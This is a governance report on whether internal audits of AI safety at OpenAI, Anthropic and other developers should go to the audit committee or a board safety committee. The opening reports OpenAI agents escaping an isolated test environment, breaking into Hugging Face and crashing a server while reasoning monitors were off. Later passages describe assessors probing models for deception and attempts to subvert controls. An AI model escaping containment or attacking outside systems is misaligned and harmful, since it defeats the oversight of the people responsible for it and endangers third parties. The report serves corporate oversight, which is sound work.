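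The events of summer 2026 raise a separate question about whether bad news reaches the committee early enough. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had already linked suspicious agent activity to the evaluation involved on June 27, but advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on those evaluations.

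Internal auditors would not have needed special knowledge of how the models worked to examine the monitoring gap or the decision to resume. OpenAI has said that the safety committee is overseeing the investigation that followed the attack, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier failures.

The committee's directors are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the commercial company. The agreements do require the company to give the foundation the resources and people it reasonably needs, which could plausibly include internal auditors' time. If so, the safety committee could request an engagement and receive the report, even though the Audit & Risk committee approved the budget and chose the chief audit executive. There is no public sign that the safety committee has tried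 to do this.

Some former OpenAI safety staff took their concerns to the safety committee. After OpenAI dismissed them in 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts as they used to. They addressed their letter to the safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, because these "hold oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI", but not to the Audit & Risk committee. Three people in a dispute with their employer may not be representative, but two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and presumably knew where safety concerns normally went.

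### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU Code of Practice. It is the document most likely to mention internal audit of safety, but it doesn't name an internal audit function. It does describe "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" to ensure the company's risk management follows the framework. In the three lines model, these reviews would normally belong to the second line.

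The framework adds a third possible recipient of safety audits, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited. That company is responsible for complying with the EU Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI presents material updates of the framework to this board and to the safety committee. The Irish board is separate from the main commercial board and the foundation's board, and it would have good reason to read an audit of OpenAI's compliance with the Code.

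OpenAI also promises to assess at least once every 12 months whether the framework is adequate, considering factors chosen by the legal function, such as new laws or changes in what models can do. If OpenAI finds that it hasn't followed the framework in matters covered by the EU Code, it must draft and carry out a plan to correct the failure. This resembles an audit finding with a repair plan, but the framework doesn't require the assessors to be independent of the people whose work they assess. It also doesn't specify which directors receive the results or who later checks the repairs. Seven roles or groups can propose updates, including the chief compliance officer and the chief information security officer, but not a head of internal audit.

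Outside review is more firmly established for OpenAI's security than for its model safety. Outside auditors examine its security controls for SOC 2 Type II reports, which cover how well controls worked over a period, and the company is certified under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The framework provides only that OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts on the assessment of systemic risk and the adequacy of safety mitigations.

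OpenAI's public account of how it governs severe risks does not rely on internal auditors, but this does not show that the company has none. For EU purposes, the published framework is a summary of a fuller document, which may well assign the assurance role that the Code describes. Companies also have internal auditors for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

OpenAI says that this framework and an older policy, the Preparedness Framework, together describe its practices. Not For Private Gain describes the new one as a weaker version. For example, the older policy covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, while the new one mostly covers models it has released to outsiders. Only the new one was written to comply with California's law, so breaking it exposes OpenAI to penalties under that law. An audit limited to legal compliance could therefore find no problems even if staff had broken a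 promise in the Preparedness Framework.

That older policy is also a flawed audit criterion because OpenAI last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring. It does not reflect the safety committee's move to the foundation or the committee's power under the memorandum to halt releases. Auditors could check whether staff followed the written procedure, but they would then have to decide whether to report that it was out of date.

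### Outside assessors and their line to the safety committee

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations would send assessors to work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the organisations as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and includes protocols for oversight and for resolving disputes. The assessors are not technically internal auditors, but the arrangements are the clearest public example of which directors OpenAI chooses to receive independent work on safety.

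Staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, are to spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out what they can do if they disagree with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions. They go first to their contact at the company, and can then take the dispute to OpenAI executives and the Safety and Security Committee. If that isn't enough, they can also raise it with the committee directly.

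The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information from the public report, so the committee may be the only group of directors that reads all the findings. Transluce mentions no role for the Audit & Risk committee.

An internal audit function would give directors more control than the Transluce pilot does. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. The safety committee hears disputes and receives results, but Transluce's terms give it no role in choosing the subject, staff or budget. The pilot also ends after six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, but the published terms do not provide for anyone to check whether OpenAI has fixed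 the weaknesses found in the pilot. However, Transluce accepts only computing costs, equipment and workspace from OpenAI, so its staff depend less on OpenAI than employees would.

The other three assignments differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
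- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, setting its own priorities within the agreed access.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

The last of these sounds more like consulting than assurance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work but welcomes the programme as a whole. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised evaluators. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. The board would set internal auditors' access in the charter.

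Under Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can request the redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. A rule like this would seriously restrict a public report on a governance-level audit, which relies heavily on interviews. It would matter much less if the full report went to a committee of directors.

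### Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, so it must have an audit committee. Its prospectus also describes a board safety and risk committee that helps oversee the safety and security of its models (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). Both committees belong to the board of the company that builds the models, so Anthropic could have internal audit report functionally to both without involving a second legal entity. We did not find the committees' charters or membership lists, or a description of Anthropic's internal audit function or its reporting line.

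Anthropic's board has seven seats, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove the directors in four of them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists who held the seats in October 2026, shortly before the company went public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, held two. Yasmin Razavi held the seat elected by preferred shareholders. The trust had appointed Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, and its fourth seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

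That left four non-executive directors for all the board's committees. If the audit and safety committees each had three members and neither included an executive, they would have had to share at least two members. Filling the vacant seat would reduce the minimum to one. Some overlap could be useful, since a shared member can tell each committee what the other has heard. Liddell would be an obvious candidate for the audit committee because he had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, as Anthropic noted when it announced his appointment.

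The vacancy also mattered for powers the full board might keep for itself. When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority. After Kreps left, they were three of the six directors. According to loops, the certificate of incorporation then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the board had split evenly over dismissing the chief audit executive, Dario Amodei could have had the deciding vote on the person whose job was to check his management. We could not establish whether this tie-break survived the public offering.

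The safety committee's authority over releases is less explicit at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan for development or deployment can go ahead. Sharma reports that the board and the trust must also approve the risk report when the case for proceeding relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

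This exception creates a problem whichever committee receives the audit. If the whole board has approved a risk report, the members of both committees have approved it, so an audit of that decision would be self-review. The chief audit executive could still examine whether the directors had accurate information. Only the trustees and outside assessors could judge the decision from outside the board, and the trustees would also have approved the report.

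Sharma asks who makes sure that Anthropic obtains the required approvals before it proceeds, which is a good description of a governance-level safety audit. Sharma recommends that companies record the reasons for any override before a release and promptly escalate a bypassed safeguard to "the responsible board committee". When a board has both a safety and risk committee and an audit committee, someone has to decide in advance which one is responsible.

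Employees may notice a breach before an auditor does. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report possible noncompliance to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Reports about that officer's conduct would go to one or more directors, but the policy did not name a committee. We could not find what route the current version provides. California's law now requires an anonymous channel in any case. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has also pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. We could not find which directors would hear from the evaluators.

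### Other developers

As Nasdaq-listed companies, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft must each have an independent audit committee, which could receive safety audits. Of the three, Microsoft is the only one whose published safety framework this report has identified as subject to internal audit. The comparison below does not cover the current committee charters and proxy statements of these companies, or those of SpaceX and its AI division, xAI, so it does not show whether they have a second committee that deals with AI safety.

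| Company | Safety committee | Audit committee | Who sits on them | Internal audit of AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit foundation, which can halt releases | Audit & Risk committee of the commercial company | Kolter chairs the safety committee; current full membership of either committee not found | Function and reporting line not found; Transluce's unredacted findings go to the safety committee |
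| Anthropic | Safety and risk committee of the company's board; charter not found | Required by Nasdaq; charter not found | Not found; the board had four non-executive directors in October 2026 | Function and reporting line not found |
| Microsoft | Not examined | Required by Nasdaq; charter not examined | Not examined | Safety framework described as subject to "independent internal audit"; reporting line not examined |
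| Alphabet | Not examined | Required by Nasdaq; charter not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| Meta | Not examined | Required by Nasdaq; charter not examined | Not examined | Not examined |
| SpaceX (with xAI) | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

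## The case for one reporting line to the audit committee

Little is public about whom internal auditors at AI companies answer to, so the case for the audit committee has to rest on ordinary corporate practice. Reporting to the audit committee is a strong convention there, and Schuett assumes it. The Chartered IIA (the UK's Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors) interprets the IIA's standard on independence to typically mean a direct line to the audit committee or the board. The most detailed statement of the convention is the Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice* (2025), a benchmark of good practice for financial firms, other companies and charities. No American AI developer has to follow this UK Code, but it sets out the audit committee's conventional powers one by one.

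Supporters of a single reporting line think the audit committee alone should control internal audit's charter, plan and budget, as well as the chief audit executive's job. A safety committee could still read safety audits. Most of the arguments for this position concern control, and only some concern who receives the reports.

### One owner for the chief audit executive

The UK Code grew out of regulators' concern that the financial industry had failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. In NEDonBoard's *Audit, risk and internal control*, someone involved in the Code from the start recalls that companies often overlooked internal audit even when its teams did exceptional work. The first edition, in 2013, gave chief internal auditors the right to attend executive committee meetings, a primary reporting line to the chair of the audit committee, and a secondary one to the chief executive.

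Under the current edition, the chair of the audit committee appoints the chief audit executive, decides when to remove them, sets their objectives and appraises them at least once a year. The committee approves the budget, the audit plan and any significant change to the plan. It also tells shareholders each year whether it thinks internal audit has enough resources. But the chair considers the chief executive's views in the appraisal and only recommends the chief audit executive's pay to the remuneration committee.

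A dispute best shows the reason for giving one committee so much power. Suppose a chief audit executive wants 100 days to test who can copy the model weights, and the head of research objects. If two committees share the audit plan, the head of research can tell the safety committee that the auditors lack the technical skill, and tell the audit committee that the safety committee is already handling the matter. Each committee may then drop the test in good faith. A single committee would hear both claims and could ask why they differ.

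The argument for one reporting line is stronger for some powers than for others. An auditor needs directors to approve a budget or a new engagement, or to provide support in a dispute with management. If a second committee also has to agree, management gets a second chance to block the request. But requiring both committees to agree before the company can remove the chief audit executive protects the auditor, because management then has to persuade two groups of directors instead of one.

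The evidence for having one committee oversee internal audit is mostly customary practice. Schuett cites five works on how hard it is for internal auditors to become or stay independent of senior management. The argument starts from that danger, but evidence of it isn't a comparison of one committee with two. The UK Code came from a group of senior internal auditors and audit committee chairs, with regulators as observers. The Chartered IIA published responses to the Code, including one from Andy Kemp, who chairs both an audit committee and a forum for audit committee chairs. He said the Code "empowers Audit Committee Chairs to elevate internal audit functions". These people know the work well, but the Code also strengthens their own position.

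The argument for a single owner covers only control of internal audit. Under the same Code, internal auditors also send consolidated reports to the board's risk committee and to other board committees as appropriate. At least once a year, these committees should receive the auditors' overall opinion on the company's risk controls and on whether the company is staying within the risks it agreed to accept. A company could therefore follow the Code closely, give the audit committee sole control of internal audit, and still send safety reports to its safety committee.

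### Legal independence

Rule 10A-3's independence test applies to a listed company's audit committee but not to its safety committee. OpenAI's first Safety and Security Committee included Altman and other executives, who could not ordinarily have joined a listed company's audit committee. A board cannot waive the exchange's rule, but if it writes a similar test into its safety committee's charter, it can later remove it, perhaps when an influential executive wants a seat.

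The legal test covers only fees and affiliation, though, and directors can have other reasons to want a launch to go ahead. Companies often pay directors partly in shares, so a director can pass the test and still lose money when a release slips. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that because many of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's commercial board, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

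At OpenAI, the safety committee may even be the more independent of the two. Its chair, Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, whereas every member of the Audit & Risk committee is a director of the company that sells the models. At Anthropic, the two committees probably share members, so the choice between them may make little difference to independence.

Independence matters most for powers over the chief audit executive's job. A chief executive who sits on the safety committee should not have a vote on dismissing the auditor who is examining the chief executive's release decisions. Independence matters less for reading reports, because managers have to see most findings anyway to agree on fixes. But if no directors outside the safety committee receive a report, any executives on that committee may be able to keep a bad result from the rest of the board.

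### Practice with plans and overdue repairs

Audit committees also have a routine for making sure that management fixes problems. Under the Chartered IIA's Code, auditors give the committee their own view of management's plans and point out significant delays. Those plans might include restricting further business until the improvements are in place. An AI developer might similarly limit access to a model until staff have fixed the system that monitors it.

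Suppose auditors find that the logs of who has accessed the model weights are incomplete, and the head of security promises to fix them by the end of March. In June the work is still unfinished. An experienced audit committee chair would ask who agreed to the new date, what protects the weights in the meantime, and whether the auditors will test the fix or rely on the security team's word. None of these questions requires knowledge of machine learning. The chair could also compare this delay with the company's other overdue findings to see whether the division is late with everything or only with safety fixes, which are different problems.

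The same experience helps the committee review the audit plan. The UK Code has internal auditors judge where the risks are highest, without letting management decide for them, and the audit committee then approves their choice. An experienced committee will notice what the plan leaves out, and might ask, for instance, why no one has audited the model evaluations since the company doubled its research staff.

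However, individual directors have this experience, and they could bring it to a safety committee. Some audit committees also have little of it. Anthropic's, for example, has worked under Nasdaq's rules only since November 2026. Directors can use the routine to find out whether a repair is late or untested, but judging whether it is technically good enough takes the expertise that critics say audit committees lack.

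The audit committee's experience is therefore a good reason for it to approve the overall plan and keep the list of overdue findings. But following up on a repair and understanding it are different skills, so that experience is a weak reason to send safety reports only to the audit committee.

### Safety claims as statements to investors

Audit committees review much of what a listed company tells its investors, and AI companies now tell investors about safety. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic described its legal form as consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. That description would be hard to audit, but auditors could check other claims in the filing. For example, according to Sharma, Anthropic states that before each model release its Frontier Red Team analyses capabilities that could help cyberattackers.

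To check this claim, internal auditors could look for the analysis of each released model and check its date. Suppose they found that the team had examined one model a week after its release. The safety committee would have to deal with a gap in a safeguard, and the audit committee would have to deal with an untrue statement to investors. American securities law can make companies and their directors liable for materially false statements. If the audit committee hadn't seen the audit, it might let the same claim into the next filing.

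A filing's emphasis is harder to judge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the company plays down the danger from AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it wants to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Auditors could compare the filing with Anthropic's internal risk assessments and report any differences. Directors and their lawyers would then have to decide whether those differences mislead investors.

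Shareholders have already sued Alphabet's directors over their oversight of AI. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a derivative lawsuit, brought on the company's behalf, that accuses the directors of ignoring signs that Alphabet was misleading the public and unlawfully training its models on creative works, images and voiceprints. The allegations concern copyright and biometric data, so they are little guide to how a court would treat a false claim about safeguards against biological weapons. Still, directors who received an audit that contradicted the company's safety claims and did nothing about it would be an obvious target for a similar lawsuit.

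The disclosure argument could also lead an audit committee to set the wrong priorities. Securities law focuses on facts that would matter to a reasonable investor, and some dangerous weaknesses might not matter to one. Poor controls on a model used only inside the company could put many outsiders at risk without much effect on expected profits. A committee that chose safety engagements by how much they mattered for disclosure might audit those controls last.

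This argument bears more directly than the earlier ones on who receives safety reports, since an audit committee can't compare the company's claims with findings it hasn't seen. But the committee only needs a copy of the relevant findings to do this. That need doesn't justify withholding them from the safety committee, or letting the audit committee alone decide which safety audits take place.

### Audits of the safety committee's own decisions

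The most serious objection to having internal audit report to the safety committee is self-review. If the committee approves the company's safety framework or clears its releases, it would receive audits of its own decisions.

Suppose a safety committee hears in March that a new model is close to the framework's threshold for dangerous biological capabilities. The committee asks for more data on the safeguards, receives it and raises no objection, and management releases the model. In September, internal auditors review the release and find that the evaluators ran the decisive test twice and told the committee only about the more reassuring result. They also find that the directors received the additional data the evening before their meeting, and that the minutes record no questions about it.

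Under the UK Code, internal auditors should examine the information that directors received, but should not second-guess decisions by the board or its committees. When they review an important event, such as the introduction of a new product, they should assess whether that information was fair, balanced and reasonable and whether people followed the procedures. The auditors in this example would therefore report the missing test result as a failure by management, without giving an opinion on whether the release was right. The safety committee, which management had misled, would have good reason to pursue that failure.

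The late papers and the lack of questions are harder to deal with, because that finding is about the committee itself. If the report goes only to the safety committee, the directors who failed to ask questions decide how serious that failure was. The missing test result is also uncomfortable for them, since strong action on it would draw attention to their having let the release proceed on incomplete evidence. If the same directors approve the audit plan, they can leave releases out of it next year. If they also control the chief audit executive's job, the auditors may soften their report without being asked.

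The IIA's standards do not cover findings about a safety committee, but they do cover similar cases. In an external quality assessment of internal audit, people from a body that regularly oversees the organisation do not count as independent. If an ethical concern involves the chair of the board, the chief audit executive should report it to the entire board. By analogy, a finding about the safety committee should go to directors outside it.

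How much a safety committee would be reviewing its own work depends on its role. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, so it shares responsibility for the releases it reviews and allows. A committee that only monitors executives' decisions, as Anthropic's appears to do, has less of its own work to defend. If the whole board has approved a risk report, sending an audit of that report to the audit committee wouldn't avoid self-review.

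Audit committee members can also have a stake in a launch they never voted on. Sharma suggests that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, including the effects on cash, customer obligations and the company's guidance to investors. If an audit committee has reviewed guidance that assumes a March launch, its members have a reason to hope that auditors find nothing wrong with it.

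### Replies to the self-review argument

One reply is that audit committees already face self-review. They review the accounts before publication, and they receive internal audits of the processes that produce those accounts. If auditors discover in September that the sales team has been recording revenue too early, their finding casts doubt on the figures the committee reviewed in April. Companies don't normally treat this as a reason to send such audits to another committee.

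This shows that self-review alone need not disqualify a committee, but outside checks on release decisions are newer and less complete than outside checks on a company's accounts. An outside accounting firm examines a listed company's annual accounts using standards that everyone involved accepts, and it can contradict the audit committee. OpenAI's embedded assessors, by contrast, are on pilots that last weeks or months and look at particular risks. Until checks on release decisions are as regular as financial audits, it matters more that some directors outside the safety committee see the internal auditors' work.

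The other reply is that most safety audits don't examine the safety committee. The cyber, classifier and incident response audits in Gomez and colleagues' sample plan examine the work of staff. Only governance-level audits examine the directors, so a company could send those to the audit committee or the full board and the rest to the safety committee.

That would solve much of the problem, but the level of an audit doesn't always show whose decision it calls into question. Suppose auditors find that a classifier blocks 70% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, but the safety committee allowed the release after hearing that the figure was 95%. The audit is model-level, but its finding is also evidence that the committee relied on a bad number. A better test is whether a finding bears on a decision the committee has already made. The chief audit executive should apply that test rather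 than the committee, which has a stake in the answer.

The company also needs someone else to receive these findings. At Anthropic, the audit committee could do so if enough of its members don't sit on the safety committee. The full board is less suitable because it includes the chief executive, who takes part in release decisions. At OpenAI, the foundation can remove every director on the commercial company's Audit & Risk committee, so those directors would be in an awkward position if they had to judge a committee of the foundation's board. The foundation's other directors would be better placed to do this, although most of them also sit on the commercial board.

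The risk of self-review is a strong reason not to let the safety committee control internal audit. Directors who take part in release decisions should not be able to dismiss the person who audits them, cut that person's budget or remove releases from the audit plan. Self-review justifies sending reports elsewhere only when the findings bear on the committee's own decisions. The safety committee still has to read those findings, because it must ask better questions before the next release, but directors outside it should receive them at the same time and judge whether its response is adequate.

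## The case for reporting safety audits to the safety committee

An audit committee that controls internal audit well can still be poorly placed to use a safety audit. A finding only helps if the directors who receive it understand it, have time for it and can act on it. Supporters of the safety committee think it meets all three conditions better than the audit committee does. In the strongest version of their proposal, the safety committee would choose the safety engagements in the audit plan as well as receive the reports, because directors who don't understand model evaluations won't know which ones to have audited.

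### Understanding a flawed evaluation

American rules set out in some detail what a director should know about accounting. Under eCFR's *§ 229.407 (Item 407) Corporate governance*, a public company must disclose whether its audit committee has at least one "audit committee financial expert". It must name the expert and state whether they are independent, or explain why it has none. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, adopted the requirement under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Being named as the expert doesn't add to the person's legal duties or liability.

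A financial expert must have five attributes, usually gained by working as a finance chief, accountant or auditor, or by supervising people in those jobs. No rule defines a similar expert for AI safety, but it isn't hard to write a rough definition.

| What makes someone a financial expert | A possible equivalent for capability evaluations |
|---|---|
| Understands accounting principles and financial statements | Understands how developers test models and what the scores mean |
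| Can assess how a company applies those principles to estimates, accruals and reserves | Can assess whether the testers made reasonable assumptions about what an attacker would try |
| Has prepared, audited, analysed or evaluated accounts of comparable complexity, or supervised people who did | Has run or reviewed tests of comparably capable models, or supervised people who did |
| Understands internal control over financial reporting | Understands the controls on who can run tests, change results and approve exceptions |
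| Understands what audit committees do | The same |

Only the last two rows overlap much. To see why the others matter, suppose a safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks. Evaluators test a new model on 100 tasks and it completes 12, so management concludes that it is below the threshold. Internal auditors later report that the model had only one attempt at each task and no hacking tools.

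A financial expert would probably notice the sampling error without help, because auditors routinely work with samples. A score of 12 out of 100 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 20%. The effect of allowing only one attempt per task is harder to judge. If the model has a 12% chance on every try at every task, an attacker who tries five times will succeed about 47% of the time (1 − 0.88⁵), but if it always solves the same 12 tasks and never the others, extra tries don't help. Testing without tools also matters because malicious users can connect a model to external tools or train it further on a particular task, as Schuett notes. The same score could therefore come from a model safely below the threshold or one well above it.

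A failed containment test is easier for an accountant to follow. If an isolated test environment could still reach one outside server, the committee should ask who approved the exception, when it expires and whether anyone watched the traffic. Directors ask similar questions about payment systems. But someone also has to judge what a capable AI agent could do with that connection, and experience in finance doesn't help much with that judgment.

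Auditors should explain their findings in plain language, which will be enough for most findings but not for those that management disputes. If the head of research tells the committee that extra attempts would have made no difference, and the chief audit executive disagrees, the directors must choose between two plain explanations. A director who can't follow the technical argument will probably side with whoever seems more senior or more confident, and at an AI company that is likely to be the head of research.

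### Evidence on expert directors

Cohen, Hoitash and colleagues (2014) predicted that directors who know a company's industry would oversee the company better, because accounting estimates often depend on how an industry operates. Their results, in *The Effect of Audit Committee Industry Expertise on Monitoring the Financial Reporting Process*, supported this prediction. They measured the quality of a company's accounts by its restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, and its discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends most on management's judgement. They assessed the audit committee's oversight of the external auditor by the auditor's fees for the audit and for other work.

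*Industry Expertise of Independent Directors and Board Monitoring* (Wang, Xie and Zhu, 2015) similarly found that companies did significantly less earnings management (adjusting the accounts to make profits look better or steadier) when independent directors with industry experience sat on the audit committee. It also found that chief executives received less excess pay when more such directors sat on the compensation committee. The result on pay suggests that industry knowledge helps directors with more than accounts.

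These results carry over to AI safety only in part. The mechanism seems general, since a director who has run evaluations can tell when a test was too easy to pass, just as one who has run warehouses can tell when an inventory estimate is implausible. But both studies rely on outcomes that researchers can observe across many companies, and there is no comparable record of evaluations that directors misread. "Industry experience" is also too broad a category for this argument, because it includes former cloud computing executives who may never have seen a test for biological weapons capability.

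Other research has found less benefit from formal credentials. Szerwo's *Audit Committee Expertise* found that since the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms, accounting experts on audit committees, even former audit partners, have not monitored financial reporting better than other financial experts. Another dissertation, *Audit committee accounting expertise and changes in financial reporting quality*, found no overall change in reporting quality after companies appointed an accounting expert, although companies with strong governance improved more than those with weak governance.

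If deep specialists add little in accounting, where directors have had decades to learn how to use them, a board should not expect too much from putting a machine learning researcher on a committee. But Szerwo compared accounting experts with people who also understood finance. An AI company may be choosing between a director who knows something about evaluations and one who knows nothing, which is a much bigger difference in expertise.

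A safety committee may not have this knowledge either. The chair of OpenAI's committee is a professor of machine learning, but no disclosure rule requires companies to say whether anyone on a safety committee understands AI. Anthropic's audit and safety committees probably share members, so its safety committee is unlikely to have many specialists whom the audit committee lacks. Whether a safety committee would understand audit reports better depends on who sits on each committee, so a board should check that before it moves any reports.

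### Time for safety audits

The *Audit Committee Practices Report* is a yearly survey by Deloitte and the Center for Audit Quality, which represents public company auditors in the United States. In the fourth edition, which drew on 237 respondents in autumn 2024, audit committees' quarterly meetings lasted two hours and 28 minutes on average, 16 minutes less than the year before. Four such meetings give a committee just under ten hours a year for the accounts, the external auditor, internal controls and everything else on its regular agenda.

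Cybersecurity already takes some of that time. The audit committee was mainly responsible for it at 62% of respondents' companies, and 71% of respondents had it on the agenda every quarter. KPMG's *2025 Audit Committee Survey Insights* found that most audit committees carry heavy risk agendas and that some are reconsidering which risks they should oversee.

In the survey by the Center for Audit Quality, though, 88% of audit committee members agreed that they had enough time for their agenda. This is a real objection to the argument that audit committees are too busy. But the members were rating their own committees, and a committee can finish its agenda by spending too little time on difficult items. Few of these members had to review audits of dangerous capabilities.

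Research on audit committee overload provides a more independent test. *Are Audit Committees Overloaded?* (Ashraf, Choudhary and Jaggi, 2024) used committee charters to measure how much companies emphasized the audit committee's oversight of financial risk management, such as hedging. Companies that put more emphasis on this extra duty had more restatements, and their audit committees met more often and lost more directors. The link with restatements was weaker when committees had more members to share the work and stronger when members served on several boards.

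The problem seems to be duties that distract the audit committee from financial reporting, rather than extra work as such. In the same study, companies whose audit committees had a larger role in overseeing internal controls, a core duty, had better financial reporting. *Are Audit Committees Suffering from Overload?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) summarises an earlier version of the study, which measured audit committees' duties by the length of their charters from 2000 to 2006. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with an 8% lower likelihood of misstated accounts.

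It isn't clear whether safety audits would be the kind of duty that distracts an audit committee. Auditors would use the same method as for other internal controls, but safety is further from the accounts than hedging is. If they did distract the committee, the study's results suggest that the accounts would be worse. The researchers measured only financial reporting, so the study doesn't show that the committee would neglect the safety audits. The study also compared different companies, and those with complicated finances may both give their audit committees more risk work and make more accounting errors.

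Still, the study gives audit committee members their own reason to welcome a safety committee. When time runs short, they are more likely to postpone a safety audit than the quarterly accounts, which have a legal deadline. A safety committee doesn't review the accounts, so it wouldn't have to postpone a safety audit to finish them.

This advantage shrinks if the same directors sit on both committees, because a second committee doesn't give them more time. The board gains a separate agenda, but that helps only if the members spend more time in total.

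### Where boards now put AI and cyber risk

When a board has another committee for risk, it often makes that committee responsible for overseeing risk management. Most large financial companies are required to have a risk committee. In the fourth edition of the survey, the risk committee had the main responsibility for enterprise risk management (the company-wide process for identifying and handling risks) at 48% of financial companies, compared with 8% of others.

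| Main responsibility | Audit committee | Full board | Risk committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise risk management, all companies | 52% | 28% | 19% |
| Enterprise risk management, financial companies | 21% | not reported here | 48% |
| Cybersecurity, all companies | 62% | 23% | not reported here |
| Cybersecurity, financial companies | 41% | not reported here | 24% |
| AI governance, all companies | 20% | 58% | 10% |

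Boards are evidently willing to move a technical risk away from the audit committee when another committee can oversee it. But in the same survey, 92% of respondents said the audit committee was mainly responsible for overseeing finance and internal audit talent. The survey is therefore much stronger evidence for sending safety reports to a specialised committee than for giving that committee power over the chief audit executive.

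Most of the companies in the AI row use AI but don't build it, and their directors have different worries from those of a safety committee at OpenAI. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) of about 600 directors of American public companies, 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property among the AI risks that concerned them most, and 44% chose large investments without clear returns. A board that keeps this kind of AI governance for itself may be treating AI mainly as a strategic matter.

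Audit committees don't seem to feel ready even for these more ordinary problems. In the newest edition of the survey, Deloitte's *Audit Committee Practices Report, 5th edition*, which draws on close to 250 responses, 82% described their oversight of AI governance as emerging or limited, and 70% thought skill in technology, including AI, would most improve their committee. External auditors seem to agree. In Corporate Board Member's *What Audit Partners Are Seeing On AI*, 57% of audit partners named AI governance as one of the biggest challenges for audit committees, ahead of cybersecurity at 51%.

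Directors at AI developers may know more than these averages suggest, but their task is also harder. Some investors already consider ordinary committees inadequate. Intelligize's *Government, Industry Hustling to Keep Up With AI* reports that activist investors have asked companies to set up dedicated board committees on AI.

### The power to delay a release

The argument from power is an analogy with financial audits. Each year, the audit committee must disclose whether it recommended that the board include the audited financial statements in the annual report, so it can hold them back if it isn't satisfied. Financial audits therefore go to directors who can block publication, and by the same logic, safety audits should go to the directors who can block a model's release.

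At OpenAI, the safety committee can halt a release or require changes to safety procedures. If auditors learned ten days before a launch that a classifier for biological weapons requests was switched off for one group of customers, the safety committee could order a delay itself. The Audit & Risk committee would first have to understand the problem, then convince the chief executive, the full board or the safety committee to act. Each extra conversation takes time and gives management another chance to argue that the launch can go ahead.

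Committee calendars could make this worse. If the audit committee meets quarterly, the average wait between a finding and the next regular meeting is about 45 days. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days. If findings arrive at random relative to both schedules, a major release has about a 40% chance of coming before that meeting (45 divided by 110).

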